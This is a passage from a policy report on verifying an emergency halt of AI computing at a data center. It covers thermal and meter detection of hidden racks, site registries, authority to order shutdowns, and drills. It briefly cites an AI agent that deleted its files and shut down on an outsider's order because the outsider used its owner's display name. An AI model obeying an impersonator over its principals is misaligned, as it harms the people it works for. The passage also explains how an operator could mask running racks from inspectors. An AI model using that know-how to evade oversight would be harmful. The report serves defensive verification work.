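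Whether a thermal image reveals the hidden racks depends just as much on the state of the other racks. Suppose the site has 50 outdoor coolers that can each remove 2 MW of heat. If the other racks are off and one cooler handles all the heat from the six hidden racks, it works at half its capacity and stands out against 49 cold ones. If the operator spreads the heat over all 50, each removes only 20 kW. A cooler that normally warms the air passing through it by 10°C would warm it by 0.1°C at the same airflow, and sun and wind on the roof would hide the difference. If the other racks are idling, all the coolers are already warm, so one warm cooler no longer stands out.

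Heat left over from before the shutdown can also make a stopped site look active, so officials should repeat the flight on a later night. A diesel generator is easier to detect than the racks it powers because its exhaust is hundreds of degrees hot. Ground sensors could pick up vibration from pumps and fans. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this useful for confirming a suspicion about a particular site, but add that an operator could dampen the vibration.

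Finding an unknown 1 MW site is much harder than checking a known one. Koopmanschap and Barten note that such a site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. They cite a program for identifying data centers in satellite images that found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size. At the example site, officials already know the address and can expect every cooler to be cold.

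A meter or a thermal image could reveal 1 MW of computing if the other racks are off, but probably not if they are idle. A government that distrusts the operator therefore has a strong reason to order a full power-off, even though restarting will take longer. If the government trusts the operator, leaving the machines idle and posting a few inspectors may be the better compromise.

### What to arrange in advance

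Most of these steps depend on information that officials can't collect in an emergency. They first need an inventory of sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*, a proposal for a global halt to the most dangerous AI development, notes that inspectors can't check how chips are used until they know where the chips are. Public sources leave large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified the facilities for only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips.

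Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centers might have to register if they use more than 1 MW, about what 1,000 H100s draw. The example site uses about a hundred times that much, so it would be covered. The threshold may have to fall, though, because the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, according to a trend cited in the proposed international agreement. If officials lowered the threshold at the same rate, it would be about 110 kW after two years, less than one rack at the example site draws.

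For each site, the inventory should list the grid feeds, generators, fuel tanks, batteries, fiber entrances and carriers. It should also record which circuits and links serve which tenants, and the meter readings when the racks are working, idle and off. Officials can take those readings during planned maintenance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI (2025)* proposes inspecting data centers during construction to make sure they have no hidden rooms for undeclared machines. The finished inventory would be valuable to an attacker, so few people should have access to all of it.

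The second requirement is a list of contacts who answer at any hour, and a way for both sides to prove who they are. Perez describes an AI agent that obeyed an outsider's order to delete its files and shut down because the outsider had used its owner's display name. Calling back on a number agreed in advance would prevent such a simple mistake.

Someone also needs the authority to act. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. Without such thresholds, an engineer who notices a problem at night may spend hours looking for a manager willing to decide. California dealt with a similar gap after a refinery fire in 2012. Perez explains that any refinery employee there may now recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. Data centers could adopt the same rule for their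 night shifts.

The government also needs its own trained people. A team for the example site would include electricians, network technicians, a cooling engineer and someone who can use the scheduler. Few governments could keep such a team for every data center, but one team could cover several sites if its members had visited each one. Utilities and carriers could lend staff under contracts signed in advance.

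The proposed UK amendment would require drills. These should cover the decision to halt as well as the technical steps, because people often fail to stop something even when they can. Perez cites a study that found airline pilots abandoned only about 3 percent of the unstable landing approaches they should have.

Two escalator accidents at the same Boston-area station suggest that preparation can help. In February 2026, riders passed a trapped man for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. When the escalator trapped a woman in July, someone pressed the stop button within about two minutes. Two accidents are weak evidence, and the second group of riders may also have remembered the first death.

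A drill at a data center can also test the checks. During planned maintenance, the operator could leave one rack running in a place known only to the organizers, and the inspectors would try to find it.
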